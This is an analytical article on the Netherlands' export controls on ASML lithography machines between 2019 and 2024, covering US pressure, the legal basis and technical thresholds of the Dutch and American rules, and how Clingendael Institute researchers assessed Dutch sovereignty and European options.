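# The Clingendael Institute on Dutch export controls for ASML and US pressure

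## ASML, the Dutch export controls and the Clingendael Institute

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, makes the machines that chip manufacturers use to print circuits onto silicon. Between 2019 and 2024, the Dutch government gradually restricted which of these machines ASML may ship to China. The United States pressed for those restrictions and issued its own rules that also covered exports from the Netherlands. Researchers at the Clingendael Institute, an international relations think tank in The Hague, have analysed why the Dutch government acted as it did and how the Netherlands and the European Union could make such decisions themselves.

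### The machines and their military use

Lithography is the chipmaking step that uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and no other company sells EUV machines. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion DUV, use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

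An immersion machine can make more advanced chips than its resolution suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* puts the resolution of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, at 38 nanometres. Chipmakers can still use them to make "7-nanometre" chips (the name of a technology generation, no longer a physical width) by printing a single layer in several passes. This is slow and spoils more chips, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that it makes little economic sense at the most advanced levels. Each pass must also line up almost exactly with the one before. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay", and both the American and the Dutch rules use it to distinguish between immersion machines.

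The US government justifies restricting this equipment on military grounds. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, argued that advanced chips make possible the supercomputing behind modern AI, and that AI speeds up military decisions, planning and logistics and has uses in radar, electronic warfare and jamming. The bureau also pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of blurring the line between commercial firms and military programmes. Where that line is blurred, a civilian buyer's assurance about end use is less reliable, which strengthens the case for controlling the equipment itself. Controls on chips alone would also leave China free to buy the machines and make its own chips.

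### From the EUV licence to the understanding of January 2023

The first Dutch restriction came well before the American rules. In 2018 it emerged that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which the broadcaster NOS identified as the chipmaker SMIC. US officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, found none, and turned to the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020). In July 2019 a White House adviser gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the consequences of China having the technology. The government did not renew the licence, and the machine was never shipped to China. The government's motive is less certain than the order of events, because Reuters relied on anonymous sources and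 Rutte's spokesperson would not discuss individual licences.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It set the threshold for logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16-nanometre generation, with corresponding limits for memory chips. Chinese-owned plants working beyond that threshold could expect to be refused any American equipment. The United States imposed the controls alone, which left a gap that Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington described in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. American firms dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment, they wrote, but Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99% of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019. They estimated that China would probably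 need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They did not publish the text. Sources told CSIS that it covered exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and that the Dutch and Japanese had also agreed to stop their firms from filling orders that American suppliers now had to turn down.

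### The Dutch order of 2023 and its legal basis

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new export controls in a letter to parliament, which appears in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), the file on arms exports of the Tweede Kamer, or lower house. The controls would cover the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some equipment for deposition, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. She said they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, prevent unwanted strategic dependence in the long term, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. She referred to talks with "international partners" without naming them. The only foreign country she named was Russia, because it could block any proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that decides by consensus and includes Russia. Dual-use goods, which have both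 civilian and military uses, normally reach European control lists through this group.

The Netherlands therefore made a national list. The EU's dual-use regulation contains a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national governments decide on the licences, and Article 9 allows a member state to add goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Other member states may then adopt the addition, though Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few countries make such equipment. Dutch law lets the minister draw up the list by ministerial order. Allen and Benson had expected the government to rely on Article 4, which covers weapons of mass destruction among other things, but it chose the broader Article 9. The letter to parliament cited technological leadership, which fits Article 9 only if losing it counts as a long-term security risk. Clingendael also published on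 how much of this power should stay with national governments.

The Dutch government gazette published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) on 30 June 2023. Since 1 September of that year, exporters have needed a licence from the minister to ship the listed equipment out of the EU. The main item on the list is immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which include ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The list also covers deposition equipment, the protective membranes for EUV masks, and related software and technology.

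The Dutch order covers machines that the Wassenaar list did not, because it uses a smaller constant in the same formula. Both use a calculated "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nanometres or less as a test. The formula multiplies the wavelength by the constant and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. ASML's immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With the Wassenaar constant of 0.35, the result is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the limit. The Dutch order sets the constant at 0.25, which lowers the result to about 36 nanometres, so the same machines need a licence. Older DUV machines that work without water cannot have an aperture above 1, so their result stays above 48 nanometres and the order does not cover them.

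The order names no country, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the step "country-neutral". That is accurate for the duty to apply for a licence. But applicants must state the destination and the end user, and Schreinemacher had told parliament that officials would weigh the country of destination in each case. DutchNews' *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September* (2023) reported that China's embassy in The Hague, which took the order to be aimed at China, denounced an "abuse of export control measures".

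### The American rule of October 2023 and the de minimis threshold

About six weeks after the Dutch order took effect, the US government used American components to target the immersion machines that the order had left out. A machine built in Veldhoven falls under US export rules if controlled American components make up more than a certain share of its value. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, this de minimis threshold is ordinarily 25% for goods going to China.

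If a machine sells for €50 million and contains €5 million worth of controlled American components, the American share is 10%. This is below the 25% threshold, so the machine stays outside the US rules. If the threshold were 0%, any controlled American content would bring the same machine under them.

The October 2023 rule set that 0% threshold for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. The Dutch order stopped at 1.50 nanometres, so the US rule added the 1970i and 1980i. ASML now needed US permission to ship these models to a limited number of advanced Chinese plants.

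The 0% threshold does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported has the item on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it does not need to add a control where another country maintains an equivalent one. Japan had listed its immersion machines in July 2023 and appears in a footnote to the rule. The Dutch controls covered machines only up to 1.50 nanometres, so the exception did not help ASML with its older models.

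### Licences withdrawn, and licensing returned to The Hague

Before the Dutch government closed that gap, it partly revoked a licence it had already granted. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, the licence covered shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, and the revocation affected a small number of customers in China. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg attributed the decision to US pressure, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). The law had required a licence since the previous September and contained no ban, although the same article cites NOS on a "formal ban" that began on 1 January. The prospect of getting a licence did change on that date, as ThePrint (2024) reported that Chinese customers had been advised not to expect any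 from then on. The 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy, but ASML did not say which ground the government had used.

On 6 September 2024, Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, extended the controls to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same band as in the American rule (Staatscourant, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2024). The change took effect the next day. Klever cited security risks that had grown with advances in technology and did not mention China directly, Van Ouwerkerk (2024) reported for AFP in *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government"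 for licences for the 1970i and 1980i, in line with the paragraph that contains the American exception. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

A stricter Dutch rule thus gave the Dutch government more say. The American exception depends only on whether the exporting country lists the item, not on how many licences it refuses. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government promised case-by-case assessment and denied that the measure was an export ban. However, Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware did not expect the Netherlands to grant licences that the United States would have refused.

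On paper, the Dutch control is wider than the American one. It applies to every 1970i or 1980i that leaves the EU, whatever chips the buyer makes, while the American threshold fell to zero only for advanced production. The ministry still expected only nine applications at the start and five a year after that. These figures are a poor guide to the number of machines, since one licence can cover shipments to several customers, as the one partly withdrawn around New Year did. The government extended the order again in January 2025, with effect from 1 April. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would press allies to go further.

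### The Clingendael Institute

Clingendael is an independent, non-profit foundation with a research department and an academy for diplomats and other professionals. Its annual report for 2025, *Towards a More Resilient Europe in an Uncertain World* (2026), gives revenues of about €21 million and a staff of 116. The ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence stopped paying it a basic subsidy in 2017 and have since commissioned research through a tender called PROGRESS, according to the institute's *Marketing and Communications*. They remain its main Dutch public funders. The institute's *Income 2024* (2025) lists them as the only two payers above €500,000, with the Ministry of Economic Affairs between €150,000 and €500,000. ASML is not on the list, which starts at €2,500. The Foreign Ministry also prepares the export-control orders, so Clingendael's researchers are assessing the decisions of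 one of their largest clients. Maaike Okano-Heijmans, whom the institute now lists as Maaike Heijmans, leads its programme on the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation and, according to its *Maaike Heijmans*, also runs PROGRESS projects for the two ministries. Rem Korteweg leads the programmes on the geopolitics of trade and on the United States. He worked at the Foreign Ministry as a strategic policy adviser for part of 2012, according to the institute's *Rem Korteweg*.

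## Clingendael authors on US pressure and Dutch sovereignty, 2022–2023

In December 2022, before the Dutch government extended its export controls to immersion DUV machines, Sanne van der Lugt and Frans-Paul van der Putten wrote about the American demands and warned the government against simply following the United States. In September 2023, after the decision, Rem Korteweg asked to what extent the Netherlands had made it independently.

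### The case against matching the American rules

Van der Lugt and van der Putten's article, *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* (2022), appeared in the institute's magazine, Clingendael Spectator, two months after the October 7 controls. Neither author was on Clingendael's staff by then. Van der Putten worked there from 2007 until 2022, according to ChinaFile's *Frans-Paul van der Putten*, and became a senior research associate on 1 September 2022, according to the Clingendael Institute's *Frans-Paul van der Putten*. Van der Lugt left in February 2021. From June 2021 to September 2023, according to van der Lugt's CV (2024), she was a senior policy adviser in the lower house for Volt, a pro-European party, and prepared debates and motions on foreign trade and other subjects. Her author page at the magazine, *Sanne van der Lugt*, describes her as a "researcher and policy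 advisor" and does not mention the party. Volt's members of parliament made much the same case in questions to the government that autumn, so the article and the questions are hardly independent of each other.

The authors base their argument on ASML's market position. ASML had a monopoly on EUV machines and, by their figure, 95% of the market for DUV machines, with Nikon of Japan holding the rest. The American controls could not work without Dutch help, which gave the Netherlands bargaining power.

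They argued that matching those controls would cost European companies much more than American ones, for two reasons. The American rules concentrated on lithography and deposition, where Europe, in their view, had a clear advantage, and left out etching (cutting the printed pattern into the wafer), where American firms were ahead. American firms also had less trouble getting export licences.

ASML also needed the income from DUV machines to pay for research into the next generation. In 2020 it sold €5.4 billion worth of them, including almost €4 billion worth of the advanced types. In the first quarter of 2022, Chinese demand for DUV machines made up 34% of ASML's sales.

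Europe's share of world chip revenue had fallen from 20% in the 1990s to 10% in 2022, and the EU wanted to return to 20% by 2030. The Clingendael authors thought the EU had only three "trump cards" for getting other players to help: ASML, the Dutch equipment maker ASM and the Belgian research centre IMEC. A weaker ASML would therefore leave the EU less able to act on its own decisions. They concluded that the Dutch government should seek backing from Paris, Berlin and Brussels and negotiate with the United States at the European level.

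The Clingendael authors also doubted that security was Washington's main aim. They thought the United States was buying time to close gaps in its own technology, and that Japan had gone along because a DUV ban would mostly hurt Nikon's only large rival. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2022), Volt's leader, Dassen, asked whether the Dutch government allowed for economic motives behind the proposed DUV ban, and Schreinemacher answered that it did. The suspicion about Japan looks weaker in hindsight, since Tokyo put its own immersion machines on a control list in July 2023.

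The article makes ASML look more dependent on China than it was. The 34% figure comes from one unusual quarter. In 2022 as a whole, China brought in about €2.16 billion, or 14% of ASML's revenue, the South China Morning Post reported. The €4 billion for advanced DUV machines covers customers everywhere, so a control aimed at China would have affected only part of it. The sum at stake was still substantial, and the link between sales and research spending is plausible.

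### What the controls cost American equipment makers

The claim of an unequal burden is the weakest part of the argument, because American companies were already losing sales when the article came out. The October 7 controls restricted goods by their end use in chipmaking as well as by list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), so an unlisted American etching machine could still need a licence if it was going to an advanced Chinese plant.

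Lam Research makes etching machines, according to Fierce Electronics' *Biden's clamp down on chips, tools to China is already working*. It stopped the shipments and support that the rules now barred. TechNode (2022) reported that the company expected to lose $2–2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, produces deposition tools, so the controls on deposition also hit an American firm. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* reported that the company forecast a loss of up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, about 10% of its revenue, and hoped licences would reduce this to $1.5–2 billion.

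Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) estimated the combined yearly loss for four American firms at $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion. Its highest estimate for Lam was $1.73 billion, less than Lam itself expected to lose. Lam's global revenue was $17.2 billion, so the loss it expected was 12% to 15% of a year's sales. ASML's entire business in China was 14% of its revenue in 2022, so a Dutch control on some of its machines could hardly have taken a larger share of its sales than Lam already expected to lose. In an interview that Reuters (2022) summarised, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said China accounted for 15% of ASML's sales, compared with 25% to more than 30% at American suppliers.

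The controls hurt American firms in late 2022, but probably less than the firms forecast to their investors, and perhaps much less. Fortune (2025) reported that the US chip sector's revenue kept breaking records for years because of the AI boom. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue was about a third before the controls, rose to 45% by early 2024, and did not fall to 31% until a year later.

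The evidence that US licensing favoured American companies is thin. In a footnote, van der Lugt and van der Putten cited American figures showing that the Commerce Department had approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC and 69% of those to supply Huawei. The rates as cited do not separate American from European applicants, so they cannot show that either group did better. For that comparison, van der Lugt and van der Putten relied on private conversations in which Dutch companies complained that their American competitors got licences faster and more often. The complaints may well have been justified, but they came from interested parties and concerned the licensing regime before October 2022.

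A narrower version of the complaint is better supported. From 2019 ASML could not sell EUV machines to China, while American firms could still sell the tools SMIC needed to print a layer in several passes instead. In *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*, van Gerven reported Wennink's view that American equipment makers had profited from the EUV ban. The October 7 controls at least reduced that imbalance. In a later question to Schreinemacher's successor, Klever, Dassen suggested that Washington had added etching technology to the controls only after Dutch companies pressed for a level playing field (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). Klever declined to discuss talks with foreign partners. If Dassen was right, the article was wrong to say that the rules left etching out.

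### The European route

Schreinemacher had answered the article's main recommendation two weeks before it appeared. During question time on 22 November 2022, Volt member Koekkoek asked whether the Netherlands should face the United States as part of one European front. Schreinemacher replied that export control was a national power, though she wanted to embed Dutch rules in a European framework as far as possible. She also warned, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* record, that if the Netherlands put its technology into a common European basket, the EU might end up giving DUV away to the Americans, and "we" would be worse off. The same exchange turned to American green subsidies, which European governments were then disputing with Washington, so it was plausible that member states without a lithography industry would make such a trade.

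Drawing on Politico's reporting, van Gerven (2023) wrote in *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* that the US first hoped to win the Dutch over through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, but gave up because the EU has no say over national security.

Nathalie van Veen offers a more general explanation in her Leiden master's thesis, *Small state influence in high stakes games* (2024). She argues that a company like ASML gives its home country more bargaining power but also isolates it, because other member states do not face the same demand and have little reason to provoke China. On that reading, van der Lugt and van der Putten misjudged where the bargaining power lay. Washington wanted restrictions on a company in Veldhoven, and the Dutch minister could agree or refuse without Paris or Berlin.

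Leaving out other EU member states still had drawbacks. Van Gerven pointed out that Chinese retaliation could hit them through ASML's supply network. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reported that the absence of EU institutions from the talks had caused controversy within the EU.

### Korteweg's account, from EUV to DUV

Korteweg's essay, *How the Netherlands Followed Washington's October 7 Export Restrictions*, is the Dutch chapter of *The Post-October 7 World*, by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, which CSIS published in September 2023. Unlike the two Spectator authors, Korteweg was on Clingendael's staff.

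He begins with what Dutch politicians worried about before the Americans intervened. From 2019 the government took a harder line on China. It blocked a Chinese takeover of the chip company SmartPhotonics in 2020 and kept Huawei out of critical parts of the 5G network. Parliament passed motions on reducing dependence on China. These measures and motions concerned Chinese investment in the Netherlands and imports from China, and politicians hardly discussed exports that might give Chinese industry a strategic advantage.

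In the EUV case, too, American pressure came before a full Dutch justification. The United States learned of the intended sale through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members share information about such exports. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it in The Hague in June 2019, a month before Rutte saw the American intelligence report. The Ministry of Defence did not set out a full Dutch argument for refusing until October 2020, long after the licence had lapsed, in an internal semiconductor strategy. The ministry warned that EUV exports would make it considerably more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced Chinese-made weapons, especially if China sold them to other countries. It also cited the risk of economic dependence and the emphatic request of the United States, which it called the country's most important security partner. Korteweg calls this a clear justification,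 but notes that it came more than a year after the American pressure. According to van Veen, the government made the strategy public only in January 2023, under the Dutch freedom-of-information law.

Nobody in The Hague seems to have thought of DUV in these terms at the time. The Wassenaar states had relaxed their control on light sources in 2014 so that it no longer covered machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In November 2020 ASML told the US government that DUV had become "trailing edge" and that companies had shipped it worldwide, including to China. Korteweg's conversations with Dutch policymakers in that period gave him the impression that they, too, considered DUV less sensitive than EUV.

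The October 7 controls changed this, and American diplomacy intensified. Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves had already visited the Netherlands in June 2022. A delegation of senators followed in November, as did Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Rutte met President Biden at the White House on 17 January 2023, ten days before the three-country talks that ended in the understanding.

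On 1 December 2022, the Dutch government published three criteria for judging exports of chip technology, covering end use, strategic dependence and technological leadership. Schreinemacher repeated these aims in March 2023, though in the 2022 version the third also included "Western standards". According to her letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet had adopted the criteria on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament in confidence the same day. That was after the American campaign against the EUV sale, but almost two years before the October 7 controls. Korteweg, however, presents them as new guidelines, part of an effort to keep up with Washington.

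Korteweg noticed an open-ended phrase in the explanatory note to the June 2023 regulation about the long-term public security interests of the Netherlands "and its allies". The government could therefore treat a threat to the United States as its own reason for restricting exports.

### Whether the decision was Dutch

Korteweg finds that policymakers in The Hague "have effectively been playing catch-up with Washington". The United States acted first each time, on EUV and then on DUV, and he questions whether the Netherlands would have adopted the 2023 regime without the American measures and diplomacy. He acknowledges that the Dutch designed the policy to suit their own preferences. They refused blanket restrictions, kept to case-by-case decisions and avoided singling out China.

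Officials, however, told him that the Americans may have nudged them, but that with more time they would have reached the same conclusions on their own. Schreinemacher had told parliament much the same in November 2022, when she described any new restriction as a fresh Dutch judgement about national security and rejected the idea that it was a step towards the United States. Korteweg reports that Dutch business people widely believed American pressure had decided the matter.

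No document can settle the officials' claim, because it is about something that did not happen, but there is evidence on both sides. The 2020 criteria support the claim, because they gave the cabinet a way of weighing such exports before October 2022, and the letter to parliament says that the weighing could change over time. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone, as Wonho Yeon recounts in the South Korean chapter of the same CSIS volume. That finding might have led the Dutch government to look at immersion machines again even without American pressure.

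On 2 December 2022, eight weeks before the three governments reached their understanding, a headline in the newspaper NRC quoted the economic affairs minister, Micky Adriaansens, as saying that the Netherlands would not restrict trade with China. Van Veen reconstructed the sequence from official documents and press interviews, and found that every Dutch policy change followed an American change or a call for one. She also found that the Dutch had some room for manoeuvre, notably in how narrowly they drew the technical limits. Van Gerven wrote more bluntly that, under the threat of unilateral American rules, the Dutch could either draw up their own controls or watch Washington block ASML's exports anyway.

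The evidence supports Korteweg on the timing, but the officials still have a case on the substance. Dutch concern about Chinese weapons was real, and the Defence Ministry had put it in writing. Its analysis was about EUV, however, and no comparable Dutch assessment of DUV is known from before the American campaign. It is therefore hard to believe that the Netherlands would have acted in 2023 unprompted.

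In *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests*, which the website 9DASHLINE published on 18 July 2023, Van der Putten observed that the government had cited security without explaining which security interests were at stake or how China threatened them. He was now writing as an independent researcher, not for Clingendael. From the published order he inferred three possible answers. China might use advanced chips directly against the Netherlands, for example in cyberattacks. Its armed forces might endanger stability in Asia, above all around Taiwan. Or the Dutch might be supporting the United States in its military and technological rivalry with China, because Europe needs American protection against Russia.

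He thought the last two would be poor grounds for the policy. He argued that withholding foreign technology was unlikely to stop China's military build-up, and that supporting American policy in Asia would not necessarily keep the peace in Europe. In his view, rising tension in Asia could instead strain relations between the EU and the United States. One can accept his demand without sharing these doubts. Controls that only slow a military build-up may still be worth having, but a government that defends them on that basis should be able to say so publicly.

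He reads too much into the order's use of "public security" where the minister had spoken of "national security". He took this as a sign that the government had the interests of the general public in mind, but a simpler explanation is that Article 9 of the EU regulation, the legal basis for the order, uses the term. His larger complaint is still valid, although Parliament had received a confidential annex with the December 2022 letter, so its members may have known more than the public did. When Klever defended the extension to older machines before the Tweede Kamer in October 2024, she mentioned advanced military uses but still did not say whose military she meant or what the Netherlands had to fear from it.

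### Korteweg's predictions and recommendations

Korteweg expected the 2023 regime to make replacing ASML's machines with Chinese ones "a national Chinese obsession", which might in time put the Dutch industry at a disadvantage. That would defeat the government's third criterion, preserving technological leadership. The counterargument is that China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology since at least 2015, when it launched its Made in China 2025 strategy, so the controls could speed up that effort but did not start it.

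He also expected the United States to involve itself in individual licences. The Dutch government foresaw about 20 applications a year and had insisted on judging each one separately, an approach meant to show its independence. In his view, each application would instead give American officials an occasion to press their opinion on the technology and the buyer.

He also thought further restrictions were plausible within a few years. The Dutch military intelligence service had mentioned China 96 times in its annual report for 2022, more than any country except Russia. In May 2023 the government had put chip technology in the strictest category of its new foreign investment screening. The November 2023 elections might bring in a cabinet with a tougher line, and the EU might also start to screen European investment in China.

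A government that learns from an American intelligence report what a machine can do for China will find it hard to reach its own conclusion first. He therefore wanted the Netherlands to build up its economic intelligence and the rest of its economic security apparatus, so that it could judge for itself how chip technology affects geopolitics. It had made a start by hiring technical experts and export-control staff and by posting economic security diplomats to Beijing and Taipei, but he considered this too little for a country with its position in the chip industry.

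Korteweg also wanted the Dutch to make their efforts part of a wider European programme to preserve and expand the chip industry, and he considered the EU Chips Act a good beginning. He argued that the Netherlands should convince Germany in particular, as a key part of ASML's supply chain, that the October 7 controls were a reason for closer European cooperation. The Netherlands should itself accept that ASML was a European champion as well as a Dutch one, and should make that case in its national technology strategy, due at the end of 2023. His proposals were more modest than those of van der Lugt and van der Putten, since he treated export controls as a national power and looked to Europe mainly for industrial strength and coordination.

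Finally, he proposed a small group of countries to replace the bilateral talks in which Washington could repeatedly pressure the Dutch. The Wassenaar Arrangement could not serve this purpose while Russia had a veto. A full successor without Russia and China would look like an American-inspired bloc against China and make it harder for the Dutch to manage relations with Beijing. So he suggested starting with one or a few technologies and the main economies that make chip equipment: Japan, the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. They would discuss common export policies and try to reach a shared view of how chips were changing geopolitics.

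Such a group would still include the United States, and Japan had already reached an agreement with Washington in January 2023. The Netherlands would gain from it only if some of the other members were willing to disagree with the Americans. South Korea had reason to, since Samsung and SK Hynix run chip plants in China that, as Yeon explains, depended on a temporary American exemption. Germany's position was less certain. Schreinemacher had told parliament that Germany was part of ASML's supplier network but did not have the technology itself, and she suspected that Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who had just been to China, might take a slightly different approach from the Dutch.

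## Okano-Heijmans on economic security and European export controls, 2019–2024

Korteweg's colleague Maaike Okano-Heijmans wanted the EU to be involved in export controls as well as in building up the chip industry. She first argued for this in 2019, when the Dutch government still hesitated to give the EU even a coordinating role.

### From the 2019 report to a "European shield"

In August 2019, a month after Rutte received the American intelligence report on EUV, Okano-Heijmans and Brigitte Dekker published *The US–China trade–tech stand-off*, a report on why the EU needed to act on export controls. Dutch policy was instead moving towards private talks with Washington. In *Balancing openness, economic security and national security*, Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker (2024) wrote that the Dutch attitude to the European Commission's role had changed slowly, and more clearly from the end of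 2022. They wrote that the government came to see that being the only country able to supply a technology also exposed it to foreign pressure.

She commented in the press during that change, in early 2023. Clingendael's *In de media* lists her on the television programmes Nieuwsuur and RTL Z on 17 January, the day Rutte met Biden. On 13 March, five days after Schreinemacher announced the controls on immersion machines, HCSS's *Joris Teer* (2023) carried her remarks to the Dutch news agency ANP. She thought China might well retaliate, though it was hard to predict how or when. It could hold up Dutch goods at customs, citing "administrative problems", and in earlier disputes it had restricted tourism and exports of rare metals. She thought a very harsh response was less likely, because China's main quarrel was with the United States and it needed the EU for trade and diplomacy. She still thought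 the Netherlands would be better off behind "a European shield".

In July 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but the rules applied to buyers everywhere. The shield Okano-Heijmans had in mind in March 2023 was against China, but in the 2024 report it also had to protect the Netherlands from the United States.

### What the chip controls taught about quantum technology

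The 2024 report is about quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for computing, communication and sensing. Okano-Heijmans, Alexandre Gomes and Dekker wrote it for Quantum Delta NL, the Dutch national quantum programme. They interviewed Dutch and foreign experts and held two workshops in November and December 2023. For the workshops, they assumed competition with China over the next five to ten years and varied how closely EU countries would cooperate by 2030 and whether the United States would act as a partner or on its own.

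Of the four resulting scenarios, the experts preferred the one with a coordinated EU and a cooperative United States. The authors acknowledged that many would call this utopian and settled for somewhat more EU coordination and US cooperation than existed in 2024. Such workshops are a good way to collect expert opinion, but they cannot show whether a more united EU would have got better terms for ASML.

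The most useful part for ASML is the explanation of why the EU had not coped with American pressure. The Commission had no mandate to act. Some national governments did not want to involve it, and others lacked the expertise. Commission officials discussed export controls with the Americans in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which had helped coordinate sanctions on Russia within weeks of the 2022 invasion. But the Commission officials knew less about export controls than national officials did and could not commit any member state. The authors therefore expected Washington to keep approaching governments one at a time.

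Okano-Heijmans and colleagues also thought European countries yield to American pressure partly because they depend on American military power, which no change in export-control procedure would alter. The eastern and Nordic member states in particular often accommodate Washington for this reason. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues thought member states would resist pressure better if they first reduced that dependence. Van der Putten had likewise linked Dutch chip policy to protection against Russia.

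These findings come from the chip controls and apply directly to ASML, but the report's warnings against controlling quantum technology too early mostly do not. Quantum technology was still largely the work of universities and young companies, and nobody knew which of them would hold the "choke points", the steps in a supply chain that everyone else depends on. Controls at that stage could cut European firms off from research partners and customers before an industry had formed. Quantum sensing, communication and computing had also reached different stages, so the report called for separate decisions on each. Immersion DUV was already a mature product in 2023, with one dominant manufacturer, and a control mainly threatened ASML's sales. The caution about quantum controls suits the organisation that paid for the research, but quantum technology did differ from chips in these ways.

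One of the warnings does apply to both. A company that withdraws from a rival country also learns less about what its competitors there can do, so a government that relies on the company's knowledge has less information when it next reviews its controls.

The paper also noted that the Dutch government had openly named technological leadership as an aim of its controls, while other governments had mostly pursued it without saying so. It suggested that the existing international regimes could discuss controls based on economic security separately from those on nuclear weapons and missiles, where agreement is broad. This looks like the paper's least practical idea, because Russia was already blocking ordinary security proposals in the Wassenaar Arrangement and would have even less reason to help Western countries keep a technological lead.

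### A coalition of technology holders

Their main proposal was a way to establish European controls without waiting for all 27 member states. Countries with advanced capabilities in a technology would first meet to decide what to control. One or more of them would then put the items on a national list under Article 9 of the dual-use regulation, as the Netherlands had done in 2023. Under Article 10, other member states can require a licence for exports of items on such a list once the Commission has published it. If enough of them did so, the national control would in practice become a European one.

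A small group of governments can move faster than the whole EU, and those without specialists could adopt a list that others had designed. The members would also share the blame if China objected. The Dutch government had already begun to encourage others to follow its national controls on semiconductors, and the Spanish government had done the same for quantum technologies. The paper proposed that the Netherlands find like-minded governments and start the talks.

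The proposal suits quantum technology better than lithography. The Netherlands, Germany and France were all investing in quantum research, so each would have something to contribute. The Netherlands is the only EU country that makes immersion machines, though Germany could join as the home of important ASML suppliers and Belgium as the home of IMEC. If Germany copied the Dutch list, an exporter could not avoid the Dutch rule by sending a machine through Germany. But the Dutch government would still decide on ASML's licences, and American officials would still take their requests to The Hague. The Netherlands would gain political support, which might matter more in a dispute with China than in one with the United States.

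Unlike the group Korteweg had proposed a few months earlier, this coalition would not include the Americans. Its members could therefore settle their own position before Washington joined the discussion.

The other recommendations covered what European governments would need to hold such a position. They included more staff to design and enforce controls, because the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau had far more people and resources than its European counterparts. They also included investment in research and in "European champions" such as ASML, and efforts to help universities and companies across the EU learn more about one another's work and concerns. Under the recommendations, the EU should also use its digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India to share information, assess risks together and develop common rules. It should aim for a more equal relationship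 with the United States through the Trade and Technology Council.

They also advised Europe to find and own choke points in the new supply chains, so that others could not do without it. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of ASML, since the Netherlands came under pressure because it owned perhaps the best choke point in the world. The advice makes sense only together with the rest of the programme, because a small country that depends on its negotiating partner for defence may not be able to use the bargaining power a choke point gives it.

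### ASML in the policy of economic security

Okano-Heijmans placed the chip controls in a longer history in *Technological de-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* (Clingendael, 6 June 2024). Dutch policy on China used to focus on trade and investment opportunities. In 2019 the government adopted the motto "open where possible, protect where necessary". She thought that by 2024 a better summary was "protect where necessary and invest in technological leadership".

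Okano-Heijmans uses the Dutch chip company Nexperia as her example. Its sale to Chinese investors in 2016 caused no controversy. By the time Nexperia bought another Dutch chip company, Nowi, in late 2022, concern about the motives behind such purchases had grown. The government later examined the deal under a new investment-screening law and concluded in 2024 that the law did not cover it, but members of parliament still called for action. Dutch officials described their measures as applying to all countries, but Okano-Heijmans had little doubt that China was the main reason for them.

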